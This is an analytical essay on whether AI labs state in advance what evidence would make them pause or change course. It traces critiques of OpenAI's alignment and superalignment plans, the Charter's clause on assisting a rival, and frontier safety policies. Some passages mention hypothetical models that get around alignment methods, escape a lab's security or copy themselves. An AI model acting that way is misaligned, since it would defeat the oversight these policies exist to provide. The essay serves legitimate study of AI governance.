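# Stating in advance the conditions under which an AI lab would pause or change course

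## What critics asked OpenAI to specify, December 2022 to early 2023

Stating conditions in advance is a proposed norm for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. A company following it says what evidence would make it halt development, or give up its approach to making the systems safe, before that evidence comes in. It does this early because a company with a finished model and a rival close behind has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result.

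In December 2022, days after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, critics began to press the company on what would make it pause or change course. They were responding to *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), in which Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described OpenAI's plan for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. The plan's eventual target was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work. OpenAI would continue to train models on human feedback. It would also train models to help people evaluate work that is too long or too hard to judge unaided; one model that wrote critical comments on summaries raised the number of flaws people found by 50 percent on average. Finally, it would train models to do alignment research themselves,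 while human researchers moved to reviewing the results. Leike, Schulman and Wu doubted that anyone would soon find a solution that works at every level of ability. They hoped it would be enough to build a system that makes alignment progress faster than people can and helps align its own successor.

Critics worried that OpenAI might use an AI research assistant to build a more powerful successor. An assistant that can do alignment research can probably also do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able rather than safer. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes Leike's acknowledgment in March 2022 that machine learning research might already be getting automated by the time such a system contributed much to alignment. At some stage, OpenAI would therefore have to choose between using a model good enough to help with alignment for safety work and using it to build a stronger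 one, and the 2022 plan contains no rule for that choice. The plan lists ways the approach could fail, including that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous. It also says OpenAI expected to adapt the approach as it learned more, but doesn't specify what findings would lead to a change.

### The parts of a usable condition

It helps to distinguish two requests. A stopping condition is evidence that a lab says in advance would make it halt training, deployment or both. A change-of-plan condition is evidence that a lab says in advance would make it drop or replace its approach to alignment. A lab could have either without the other. For example, it might switch alignment methods without ever pausing training, or halt training for a year and then resume with the same method.

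An outsider can hold someone to either kind only if it specifies what will be observed, what level counts as the threshold, what action follows, and which person or body decides whether the evidence meets the threshold. If the action is a halt, there should also be a restart condition, meaning what the lab must show before work resumes.

In *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (2022), the AI safety writer Akash Wasil imagined an assistant that triples research productivity, and asked whether OpenAI would keep its existing balance between capabilities and alignment work. He also asked how the company would decide whether to build the next model after a useful assistant, and who would be responsible for that decision. In a complete answer, OpenAI might commit to timing its researchers on a fixed set of projects, with and without the assistant. If the assistant made them at least three times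 as fast, OpenAI would stop training larger models and dedicate the assistant to alignment work. A safety committee with the power to overrule the chief executive would review the results. Training would resume when outside reviewers agreed that the company's tests would catch deception in the next model.

These details are only illustrative, and Wasil proposed none of them, but they show why each part is needed. Without the threshold, staff can argue indefinitely about whether the assistant is really that good. Without the committee, the people who most want the next model decide whether building it is allowed. Without the restart condition, the halt lasts until someone with authority becomes impatient and ends it.

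### Wasil's six steps

Wasil thought OpenAI's plan had to get through six steps to avoid catastrophe, and he graded how well the company had covered each.

| Step | Wasil's grade |
|---|---|
| Build an AI assistant that can help with alignment research | Adequate |
| Use it mainly for alignment research, and slow or stop capabilities research when necessary | Inadequate |
| Evaluate the alignment strategies the assistant proposes | Unclear |
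| Work out when it is acceptable to scale up to a stronger assistant, and prevent anyone from doing so sooner | Unaddressed |
| Use a powerful aligned system to end the period of acute risk | Unaddressed |
| Work out what future humanity wants, and use AI to reach it | Unaddressed |

OpenAI has a fair reply on the last two. A plan for alignment research need not also be a plan for the future of humanity, and Leike and his co-authors had said they were leaving aside questions such as whose values a system should follow. That reply doesn't cover the fourth step, because a plan to use each model to help align the next one has to include some way of telling when the next one may go ahead.

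Wasil gave several reasons to doubt that OpenAI would slow down when the time came. By his count it had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment, so an AI assistant there would mostly serve capabilities. Rivals would be only months behind. A system good enough for alignment research would also be good enough for medicine or energy, and the pressure to use it for them would be enormous. His most interesting reason concerns well-meaning staff. A researcher whose assistant doubles the pace of alignment work will notice that a slightly larger model might multiply it by ten, and can reason that the larger model will be fine because every earlier one was. The plan's own goal would then always be a reason to take the next step, and it is hard to see what in the plan would ever override it.

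Wasil asked under what circumstances OpenAI would "speed ahead" and when it was committed to slowing down. He asked what the company would do if a lab with a poor reputation for safety were slightly behind it or slightly ahead, or if there were only a half-confirmed rumour to that effect. Besides these questions about stopping conditions, he asked for something closer to a condition for changing the plan. Much of OpenAI's approach depends on gradual progress, because lessons from weak models have to carry over to strong ones. Wasil asked how the company would find out whether progress was likely to jump, how its alignment plan would change if the evidence suggested a jump, and how it would proceed if the matter stayed uncertain.

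The post's weakness as a request is that it contains many questions but no candidate answers, so a company could satisfy most of the list with a few paragraphs of reassurance. The closest the post comes to a number is the speed-up in the tripling example.

### A challenge to publish plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long warned of catastrophe from AI, had made another request at the start of the same month. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote it up in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022). Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach but praised the company for publishing its plan, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. A lab that expected to resolve some crucial uncertainty later could publish a branching plan. The two argued that a written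 plan makes a project state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice when new information contradicts them.

A branch of this sort outlines a condition for changing plans, with the lab doing one thing if the uncertainty resolves one way and something else otherwise. It need not be a condition for stopping, so a lab could satisfy the challenge with a plan in which every branch leads to a larger model.

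One reader who accepted OpenAI's invitation to criticise its plan was more exacting, asking the company to state its assumptions explicitly, publish predictions that could prove them false, and set up a system that checks the predictions and forces a correction if they fail. The reader also pointed out that the plan assumes either that OpenAI can hold off on the next model until it has aligned the current one, or that the current one will not cause a catastrophe in the meantime. The reader saw no evidence that OpenAI could hold off, and asked which organisational procedures would allow it. Of everything critics wrote that winter, this reader's request comes closest to a specification, because it covers what to observe, what to do in response, and the mechanism that connects the two.

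Some readers thought the challenge unfair. Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan at all, but he and his colleagues had not checked with either company. A reader commenting on Bensinger's EA Forum post objected that sending the labs a draft would have taken little effort, and doubted that the labs had done so little strategic thinking. Others asked what MIRI's own plan was. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute had no plan for solving alignment at the time, though it was not building AGI either. The staff member said MIRI had committed fully to one set of research directions from 2017 to 2020, then concluded that progress was too slow to leave significant hope. MIRI had changed its plan in response to evidence, but the staff member did not say whether it had set the standard for progress in advance.

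### Leike's reply about compute

Leike welcomed the criticism in the comments and pointed readers to a longer defence, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He later co-led the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to align systems much smarter than humans. In a passage of the defence that Wasil quotes, Leike wrote that alignment research was short mainly of talented people. Once AI systems did much of the work, he argued, OpenAI could move computing power between alignment and capabilities, and could spend more on alignment whenever its alignment techniques fell short. He added that "additional resources are much easier to request" than a halt to work that excites other people.

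This is surely right about office politics, and Wasil agreed, but he answered that computing power would probably not be the main constraint. If assistants could serve either purpose, the important factor would be how much the company used them for capabilities, so somebody would still have to ask people to stop.

If OpenAI grants the extra computing power and the alignment techniques still fall short, Leike's argument leaves only the request he had just described as harder to make. He gave no test for when techniques count as inadequate, and he did not say whether OpenAI would delay the next model while the alignment researchers caught up. He also wrote as someone who would have to make a request, which suggests that the power to halt lay elsewhere in the company. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), an essay by the forum writer Raemon, made the general point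 a few months later that a lab following a plan like OpenAI's also needs a concrete plan for the organisational problems.

Leike held that the burden of proof always lies on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned, which could have been the basis for a stricter rule. Taken literally, this makes halting the default, because a lab could not have a new system without that demonstration and would not need a list of warning signs. Wasil strongly agreed with the principle. But a lab can apply it only if somebody has defined "sufficiently aligned", and in the forum discussion of Leike's essay a reader asked what such a proof might look like.

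Another participant there worried that AI would be poor at the philosophical parts of alignment research. Training AI to do this reasoning might work, it might clearly fail, or it might appear to work while the researchers accepted persuasive but wrong arguments. The participant asked what the backup plan was if it clearly failed. This was a request for a condition for changing course, and nobody in the thread supplied one. Conditions for the third outcome would be even harder to write in advance, because the evidence that should trigger a change would look like success.

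### "Planning for AGI and beyond"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showed Soares a draft of the company's next major statement before it came out in February 2023. One sentence said, in effect, that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift at some point, in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans. Soares commented that this was too vague for him to quite understand, and that he would appreciate seeing it spelled out.

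OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as published in 2023, says the company would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The last three words are new, and they narrow the promise by specifying which plans would change. Continuous deployment was OpenAI's policy of releasing a series of ever stronger models so that society could adjust to each. Changing that policy might mean fewer or later releases, and would not have to affect training. The sentence lists harms that might prompt a change, such as empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, but OpenAI did not say how much of any of them would be enough, or who would decide.

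Soares proposed no threshold of his own for this sentence. Elsewhere in his comments he argued that capabilities were far ahead of alignment, and that if capabilities progress paused, there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on. OpenAI's published version added a line on the importance of raising the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. Such a ratio might be measurable, but OpenAI gave no figure for it, no way to measure either kind of progress, and no consequence if the ratio fell.

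OpenAI came closer to a stopping condition when it called for "public standards about when an AGI effort should stop a training run", release a model, or withdraw one from use. It also favoured independent audits before release, and thought that independent review before training and limits on the growth of computing power might become important at some point. The call for standards was notable coming from a leading developer, but it did not include a draft. Labs started publishing their own versions, the frontier safety policies, in September 2023.

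Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), compared the statement to an imaginary one from ExxonMobil. In it, the company says that preventing climate change is its core value and promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched, but might also wonder whether the threat becomes real at any single moment, whether that moment has already passed, and whether the company will keep pumping oil until then.

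Alexander conceded that an AI company has better reasons than an oil company to postpone its caution. A lab with a two-year lead can use that lead only once, and alignment researchers may learn more from two years of studying nearly dangerous systems than from two years of studying chatbots. He doubted that labs really had such leads, since competitors had matched OpenAI's models within months. He also pointed out that the argument depends on companies turning into "model citizens when the stakes get higher". If that is the strategy, the most important thing to write down is when companies will make that change.

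Alexander argued that if OpenAI truly wanted society to adapt step by step, it would release one model, wait until society had adjusted and alignment researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. That amounts to a very demanding restart condition. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Even so, Alexander was inclined to thank the company and hold it to its word. He asked for firmer "trigger-action plans" to prevent it from changing its criteria later, and set himself a reminder to check in March 2024 whether anything had come of it.

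### The Charter's clause on assisting a rival

Alexander's request responded to a passage in OpenAI's Charter, which OpenAI published in April 2018, according to Simon Willison (2026). In it, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

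The Charter clause comes closer to a usable condition than anything in the 2023 statement. It gives something to observe, a rival's progress towards AGI, which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It has a threshold with a probability and a period, although OpenAI offered it only as an example. The action is drastic and fairly clear. But OpenAI named nobody to apply the clause. Alexander asked who decides whether a project has a better-than-even chance, what counts as AGI, and which projects are safety-conscious. There is also no restart condition, so it is unclear what would happen if OpenAI stepped aside and the favoured rival then stalled or grew careless. The clause is also peculiar in that no discovery about the danger of OpenAI's own models would trigger it.

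OpenAI kept the Charter when it restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain's *November update* reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now has approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a model's release. This establishes who can decide to stop a release, which is a separate task from judging whether a rival has come close to AGI.

*Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* (2026) argues that the charter's condition for giving up the race has now been met. By then, Altman's forecasts put AGI roughly two years away, and OpenAI's flagship models trailed those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards. The essay uses the mismatch effectively to show how far OpenAI's founding principles have drifted from its incentives, but it is less convincing as proof that the condition has been met. A forecast that somebody will build AGI within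 two years does not mean that any particular rival has a better-than-even chance of doing so, and a leaderboard ranks today's models without measuring who will build AGI first. OpenAI would also have to agree that the leading rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. These objections can be raised only because OpenAI never said who would settle them.

In April 2026 Altman published a new statement of OpenAI's principles. It does not mention stepping aside for another project, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026). The Charter, including its clause on stepping aside, stayed on the company's website.

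## The dispute over how OpenAI would know superalignment was failing, from July 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI gave its alignment plan a deadline. It wrote in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, that it had no way of controlling a potentially superintelligent AI and that its existing techniques would not scale to one. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, would try to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date. The method was much the same as in 2022. OpenAI would first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it at enormous scale.

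OpenAI also expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially" as it learned more. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), a line-by-line reading of the announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the plan could work, but this passage gave him hope. A team that notices its plan is failing can still switch to a better one, but OpenAI had not said how the team would notice.

### Leike's three signals

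Yudkowsky asked Leike how he would tell if the team was failing, or not moving fast enough. Leike replied that the team would "stare at the empirical data as it's coming in". He said it could measure progress on separate parts of its research roadmap, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and monitor how quickly the technology developed.

Progress on the roadmap was easier to measure than it sounds. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described one test in detail. Researchers plant subtle flaws in answers to a task, then train a model to tell flawed answers from sound ones, which shows how many of the flaws it can detect. They then ask a version of the same model to criticise the flawed answers and count how often it mentions the flaw. If the model can detect 90 percent of the flaws but mentions only 50 percent, there is a gap of 40 percentage points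 between what it can detect and what it reports. Leike called this the discriminator-critique gap.

Leike said that a large gap would be very worrying, because it would mean that people relying on AI help were missing a lot. He did not say how large the gap would have to be, or what the team would do about it. OpenAI could still have used the gap to set a condition for changing course, for instance by saying that it would stop relying on AI-written critiques if the gap failed to shrink over two generations of models.

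The argument was mostly about GPT-5. Mowshowitz thought it would be "fatal" to judge superalignment by how well current models were aligned, since the project existed because techniques that work on those models might fail on much smarter ones. For example, he expected Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model correct its own answers against a list of written principles, to work only on models capable enough to carry out the procedure but not capable enough to get around it. A lab that tested the method within that range would see it succeed and learn little about whether it would work on more capable models. A test on GPT-5 could also wrongly count against a technique that would eventually work, if the model wasn't smart enough to use it.

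Leike replied in the comments on Mowshowitz's post, agreeing that a better-aligned GPT-5 would not mean that anyone was solving how to align superintelligence. But he said his team was trying to align an automated researcher at roughly human level, so its techniques had to start working on some less capable model, and GPT-5 was a good candidate.

There was good reason to test the techniques on GPT-5, but that didn't settle how to interpret the result. Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2023 interview that the techniques he really needed might not work well on GPT-5 yet, but that without progress along the way it would be hard to claim the team was getting anywhere. A good result would prove little about superintelligence, and the team could attribute a bad one to the model's limitations. To make GPT-5 a test the plan could fail, Leike would have had to say beforehand which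 result would count against it.

Mowshowitz objected less to monitoring the pace of the technology. He wrote that the more capable the systems become, the more a lab has to ask whether to stop making stronger ones, though a sudden jump in capability might leave it no time to ask. The pace of the technology is the most directly relevant of Leike's signals to the decision to stop, but Leike gave no figure for what pace would be too fast.

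### What Leike told interviewers about stopping

Leike gave a more specific schedule to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP. He said that about two years in, by mid-2025, the team should have a good sense of which techniques could align the automated researcher, and should have broken the problem down so far that most of the remaining work was engineering. A year later the automated researcher should be mostly done. Outsiders could have checked these milestones, at least roughly. Leike added that the project might take longer if models weren't yet good enough to do the research, but that the problem would then also be less urgent.

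Filan then asked about the case where capable models arrive on time but alignment does not. Leike said that OpenAI would have to tell the public it had missed its goal. Its next steps would depend on the state of the world, including whether the team could somehow get more time and whether its approach had been misguided. When Filan summarised this as letting people know and then working out what to do, Leike conceded that it was "a pretty high-level answer".

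Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked whether there was a plan for delaying deployment if the team thought deploying was a bad idea. Leike said the team would have to be honest about where things stood, publish its evidence, and make the case that "we should all chill out". That might mean slowing capabilities research, but he thought all the leading labs would have to work it out together, and he didn't know what would happen. OpenAI's nonprofit board would make the final decision. It could refuse to deploy a model even when there was a commercial reason to go ahead, but OpenAI had not said what evidence would oblige the board to call a halt.

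Wiblin also put a listener's proposal to Leike, who had earlier defined success as the scientific community agreeing that alignment was solved. The listener asked whether OpenAI could commit not to deploy systems above some capability level until there was broad scientific agreement that alignment was solved for such systems. This is close to a complete stopping condition based on Leike's own standard. It includes an outside judge and a restart condition, but doesn't specify the capability level. Leike replied that OpenAI would have to convince the scientific community in the end, because he didn't think the world would let it build something catastrophically dangerous. His reply was a prediction about other people's behavior and didn't address what OpenAI would promise.

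Leike himself supplied a good argument for such a promise. He told Filan that he worried less about a system everyone agreed was misaligned, which nobody would deploy, than about one that was probably fine. In his example, releasing the system would earn a billion dollars a week, but a few experts are still worried, so the company waits a week. The experts investigate, find nothing conclusive, and ask for more time while the pressure to release grows. Leike's remedy was to get much better at measuring how aligned a system is. Better measurements would help, but in his example the results are inconclusive and somebody still has to decide. If the company had agreed beforehand what it needed to see before release, the worried experts wouldn't have to win the argument for delay again each week.

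### What critics wanted OpenAI to promise

Mowshowitz wrote that there was no shame in failing or in taking longer than four years, "but if you know you don't have a solution, what will you do?" This was the mildest of the demands, since OpenAI could have answered it in a paragraph without binding itself to anything.

An AI safety advocate posting as Simeon hoped that Sutskever would write down the plan's core assumptions in as falsifiable a form as possible, so that he would change his mind if they proved wrong. This was a request for a change-of-plan condition, and OpenAI could have met it without slowing down. One obvious assumption to include was Leike's belief that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. Most of the plan depends on this, because people have to be able to recognise good work by an AI system that they could not have produced themselves. In support, Leike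 had cited a figure of 77 percent for how often reviewers agree on whether to accept a scientific paper, but Mowshowitz thought that figure was terrible. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand is meant to prevent this kind of disagreement over what a result shows.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went furthest, calling for a binding commitment that OpenAI would abandon capabilities research if it did not solve alignment within four years. Without one, he wrote, all its talk of safety was "just vacuous PR". The entrepreneur Liron Shapira called Miller's proposal the obvious sane thing to do, and made a similar case that month in an opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

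Miller's demand specifies a clear action and date, but the date is a weakness. The danger of unsolved alignment depends on what AI systems can do, and nobody knew what they would be able to do by July 2027. If progress stalled, OpenAI would have to give up research on models that threatened nobody. If superintelligence looked imminent in 2025, the company could still carry on for another two years. Miller also didn't say who would judge whether OpenAI had solved the problem. OpenAI itself would be a poor choice, because it would lose its main business if it judged that it had failed.

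Mowshowitz preferred a commitment to halt capabilities work beyond some threshold until the superalignment work was done, ideally with other labs or regulators joining in. This is a better design because the halt would begin when systems reached a certain level of ability, whatever the year, and it would include a condition for restarting. But he didn't name a threshold, and someone would still have to decide when the superalignment work was done.

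### Whether a promise would have helped

Mowshowitz said he would like such a commitment but gave two reasons for not insisting on it. First, he thought OpenAI had already strongly implied that it would halt. If a company has a team whose whole job is to align superintelligence, and the team doesn't claim success, then presumably the company won't build it. If the company built it anyway, it would probably have fooled itself into thinking the team had succeeded. Second, a binding promise might make such self-deception more likely, because staff who knew that admitting failure would shut down the company's research would have one more reason to conclude that the team had succeeded.

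The worry about self-deception is plausible, and it applies to every stopping condition that a lab judges for itself. But it is a better argument for an outside judge than against making a promise. Leike told both Wiblin and Filan how easy it is to convince yourself of something you want to believe, and concluded that outsiders had to check the results. The claim that a halt was already implied is weaker, because it assumes that the team will still be there to report that it hasn't succeeded.

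Sherjil Ozair doubted that Sutskever would want to write conditions down at all. Replying to Simeon, he said that Sutskever does not work by listing assumptions or worrying about whether they are falsifiable. According to Ozair, Sutskever believes that all problems are solvable, tries every viable approach, and is slow to declare any of them a failure, but shifts his attention when other ideas look more promising. Mowshowitz saw nothing irrational in dividing effort this way, provided that the problem is worth attempting. The method lets a team move from one approach to another, but it has no point at which the team would conclude that none of them is working, and a stopping condition needs one.

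In the forum discussion of the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defended this attitude. He suggested that a startup founder should at first spend almost no time thinking about whether to close the company, but plausibly a lot of time thinking about whether to change direction, and he expected that Sutskever did think about changing direction. Mowshowitz replied that his biggest mistake with MetaMed, a company he had founded, was thinking too little about shutting it down and doing what he could to keep it going, although he and his colleagues had thought a good deal about changing direction.

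The reply is good because MetaMed had done what Ngo recommended. Its founders had considered other plans and still missed the point at which they should have stopped. A founder who stops too late also mostly hurts investors, staff and customers, whereas OpenAI had warned in its own announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Ngo's advice may still be right for the researchers, who probably do better work if they expect to succeed, but that is a reason to have somebody else decide when to stop.

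Wasil, who had asked in 2022 when OpenAI would slow down, gave another reason for writing things down in a 2024 comment to an Anthropic researcher. He warned that without pre-registration, a lab's definition of good safety research may drift towards whatever the lab is already doing. In pre-registration, a practice from medicine and psychology, researchers record what they will measure, and how, before they collect data, so that they can't choose the measure that makes the results look best.

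The superalignment project's goal left much room for drift. Leike told Filan that the four-year goal included aligning systems much smarter than humans, with the automated researcher as a step on the way. Yet one forum commenter reported hearing from an OpenAI insider that the goal was only to build the automated researcher. This is hearsay, but the two goals are very different, and a company that had quietly settled for the easier one could have claimed success in 2027. Oliver Habryka, another critic, was willing to bet that the team would end up confined to work with immediate economic value. Leike replied that some of its work would have such value, but most of it probably wouldn't.

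Leike expected to add research areas and drop others over the four years, so it would have been unreasonable to hold him to the methods he favoured in July 2023. But the team could have pre-registered its tests and left itself free to change everything else.

### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team on 17 May, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post tracking the news. Scott Aaronson, a member of the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting it up and merging it into other teams. The project was planned for four years and had lasted about ten months. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He did not mention a bad result on any of his three signals. Peter Salib (2024)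 stated his conclusion in his title, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. What it did receive came out of a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. The 20 percent promise had looked like the most precise part of the announcement, but it was too vague to enforce. One of the people said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the last. On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team.

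The shortfall also weakens Leike's 2022 argument about how easily a safety team could get more resources, since his team did not even get what OpenAI had publicly promised.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, fifteen months after disbanding the superalignment team, which had planned to learn from the model. Leike had never named a result that would count as failure, so whatever OpenAI found out about GPT-5's alignment could not be compared with a criterion he had set in advance.

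The four years end in July 2027. Leike told Filan that OpenAI was accountable for the goal and would have to tell the public if it fell short. The company can still tell the public without him. In its announcement, OpenAI defined success to include evidence that would convince the machine learning community, so it would need to say whether it has that evidence.

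## Written stopping conditions in lab policies, September 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, two months after OpenAI announced its superalignment team. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow the policy's safety procedures. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. These documents are known as frontier safety policies.

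The policies share a conditional rule. Each lab picks an ability that could do great harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which ordinary precautions no longer suffice. The lab tests its models for the ability, and if one reaches the threshold before the required safeguards are ready, the lab must stop until they are. A lab that finishes its safeguards on time never has to stop, so the rule is much easier to accept than the binding promise critics wanted from OpenAI in the summer of 2023, which would have required the company to stop if alignment remained unsolved.

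### Anthropic's rule in numbers

Anthropic sorted its precautions into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could survive and copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Anthropic could release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

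A model's abilities grow throughout training, but serious tests are slow and labs run them only at intervals, so a model could become dangerous between tests. Anthropic tracked effective compute, roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvements in method. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous.

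Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute (the units are invented). With a sixfold buffer, the tests give a warning from 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, sees nothing, and continues training until the next test is due, after a fourfold increase, at 396 units. That test gives a warning, and the model can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it becomes dangerous. With a threefold buffer, the model would become dangerous at 300 units, and Anthropic would pass that point without noticing. With a fourfold buffer, it would become dangerous at 400 units, so the second test would begin just in time, but the model would pass that point if training continued while staff ran the test. Anthropic therefore made the buffer larger than the interval between tests.

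If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause and investigate. If the test had been too sensitive, Anthropic would write a better one and get its board's approval for the change before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training would wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put the security measures for it in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

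This has nearly all the parts of a usable condition. The weakest part is who judges whether the condition has been met. A designated officer would report to the board on compliance, but nobody outside the company had to agree that a model was safe.

Anthropic revised these numbers after thirteen months. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that by October 2024 it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and, in other rounds, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But the arithmetic above protects people only if someone has measured the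 buffer. The 2024 version dropped the sixfold figure, kept the fourfold interval, and allowed six months between tests instead of three.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

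| | What triggers a halt | Training or release | Who decides | What permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A test warns of the next safety level before the safeguards are ready | Both | Anthropic, with a designated officer overseeing compliance | The missing safeguards, or proof that the test was too cautious |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Risk that stays "high" (for release) or "critical" (for development) despite safeguards | Both, at different levels | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Safeguards that bring risk down to "medium" for release or "high" for development |
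| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A test gives an early warning before the safeguards are ready | Both, but the lab may choose other measures, such as more precise tests | Google DeepMind | The missing safeguards |
| Seoul, 2024 | Risk above a threshold that safeguards cannot bring down | Both | Each company, by thresholds it sets itself | Safeguards that bring risk below the threshold |

The Seoul pledge has the most sweeping wording, since its signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and may revise them. For example, in a progress report for the next summit, in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still gave the limits from its 2023 framework, which it replaced about two months later.

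OpenAI's 2023 rule was also looser than its headline suggested. A model with "critical" abilities could stay in development if safeguards brought its rating down to "high", and work to make it safer could continue whatever its rating. An internal Safety Advisory Group would weigh the evidence, but the chief executive could decide without it. OpenAI also told the group that pausing would be a last resort.

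Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was pleasantly surprised by much of the framework. He liked that OpenAI would test at every doubling of effective compute, more often than Anthropic, and that the board could overrule the chief executive. His main structural complaint was that nobody could veto a decision to go ahead. He compared this with the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but could not prevent it. He wanted any risky step to require approval from the technical team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board.

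He also objected that OpenAI planned to stop after a model became critical, rather than as soon as further training might plausibly make it so. This is only partly fair, because OpenAI's rule also applied to models it forecast would become critical, and in one of its worked examples staff give warning six months ahead. But the chief executive would have to accept that forecast while the model was still harmless and months from release.

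Mowshowitz thought several thresholds were too high, especially the one for autonomy. OpenAI would halt development only when a model could, for example, do AI research entirely on its own or escape the company's security. Mowshowitz would have halted at the level below, at least until superalignment research had advanced. OpenAI's thresholds did not depend on progress in alignment.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

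OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It keeps two thresholds, High and Critical, and tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

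This is blunter than the 2023 wording, but OpenAI had not written the Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so it would be writing the condition for restarting when it most wanted to restart. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it was rewriting the framework after finding preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

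In 2022, Wasil asked what OpenAI would do with an assistant that tripled research productivity. OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement come closest to an answer. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The assistant Wasil described would probably reach High, and OpenAI's rule would then require stronger security, but it would not require the company to slow capabilities research or move the assistant to alignment work.

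OpenAI lists two signs of the Critical level. The first is a superhuman AI research scientist. The second, which OpenAI labels a lagging indicator, is improving models by a full generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. At one generation every four weeks, a lab that waited three months to confirm the trend would have built about three new generations before it stopped.

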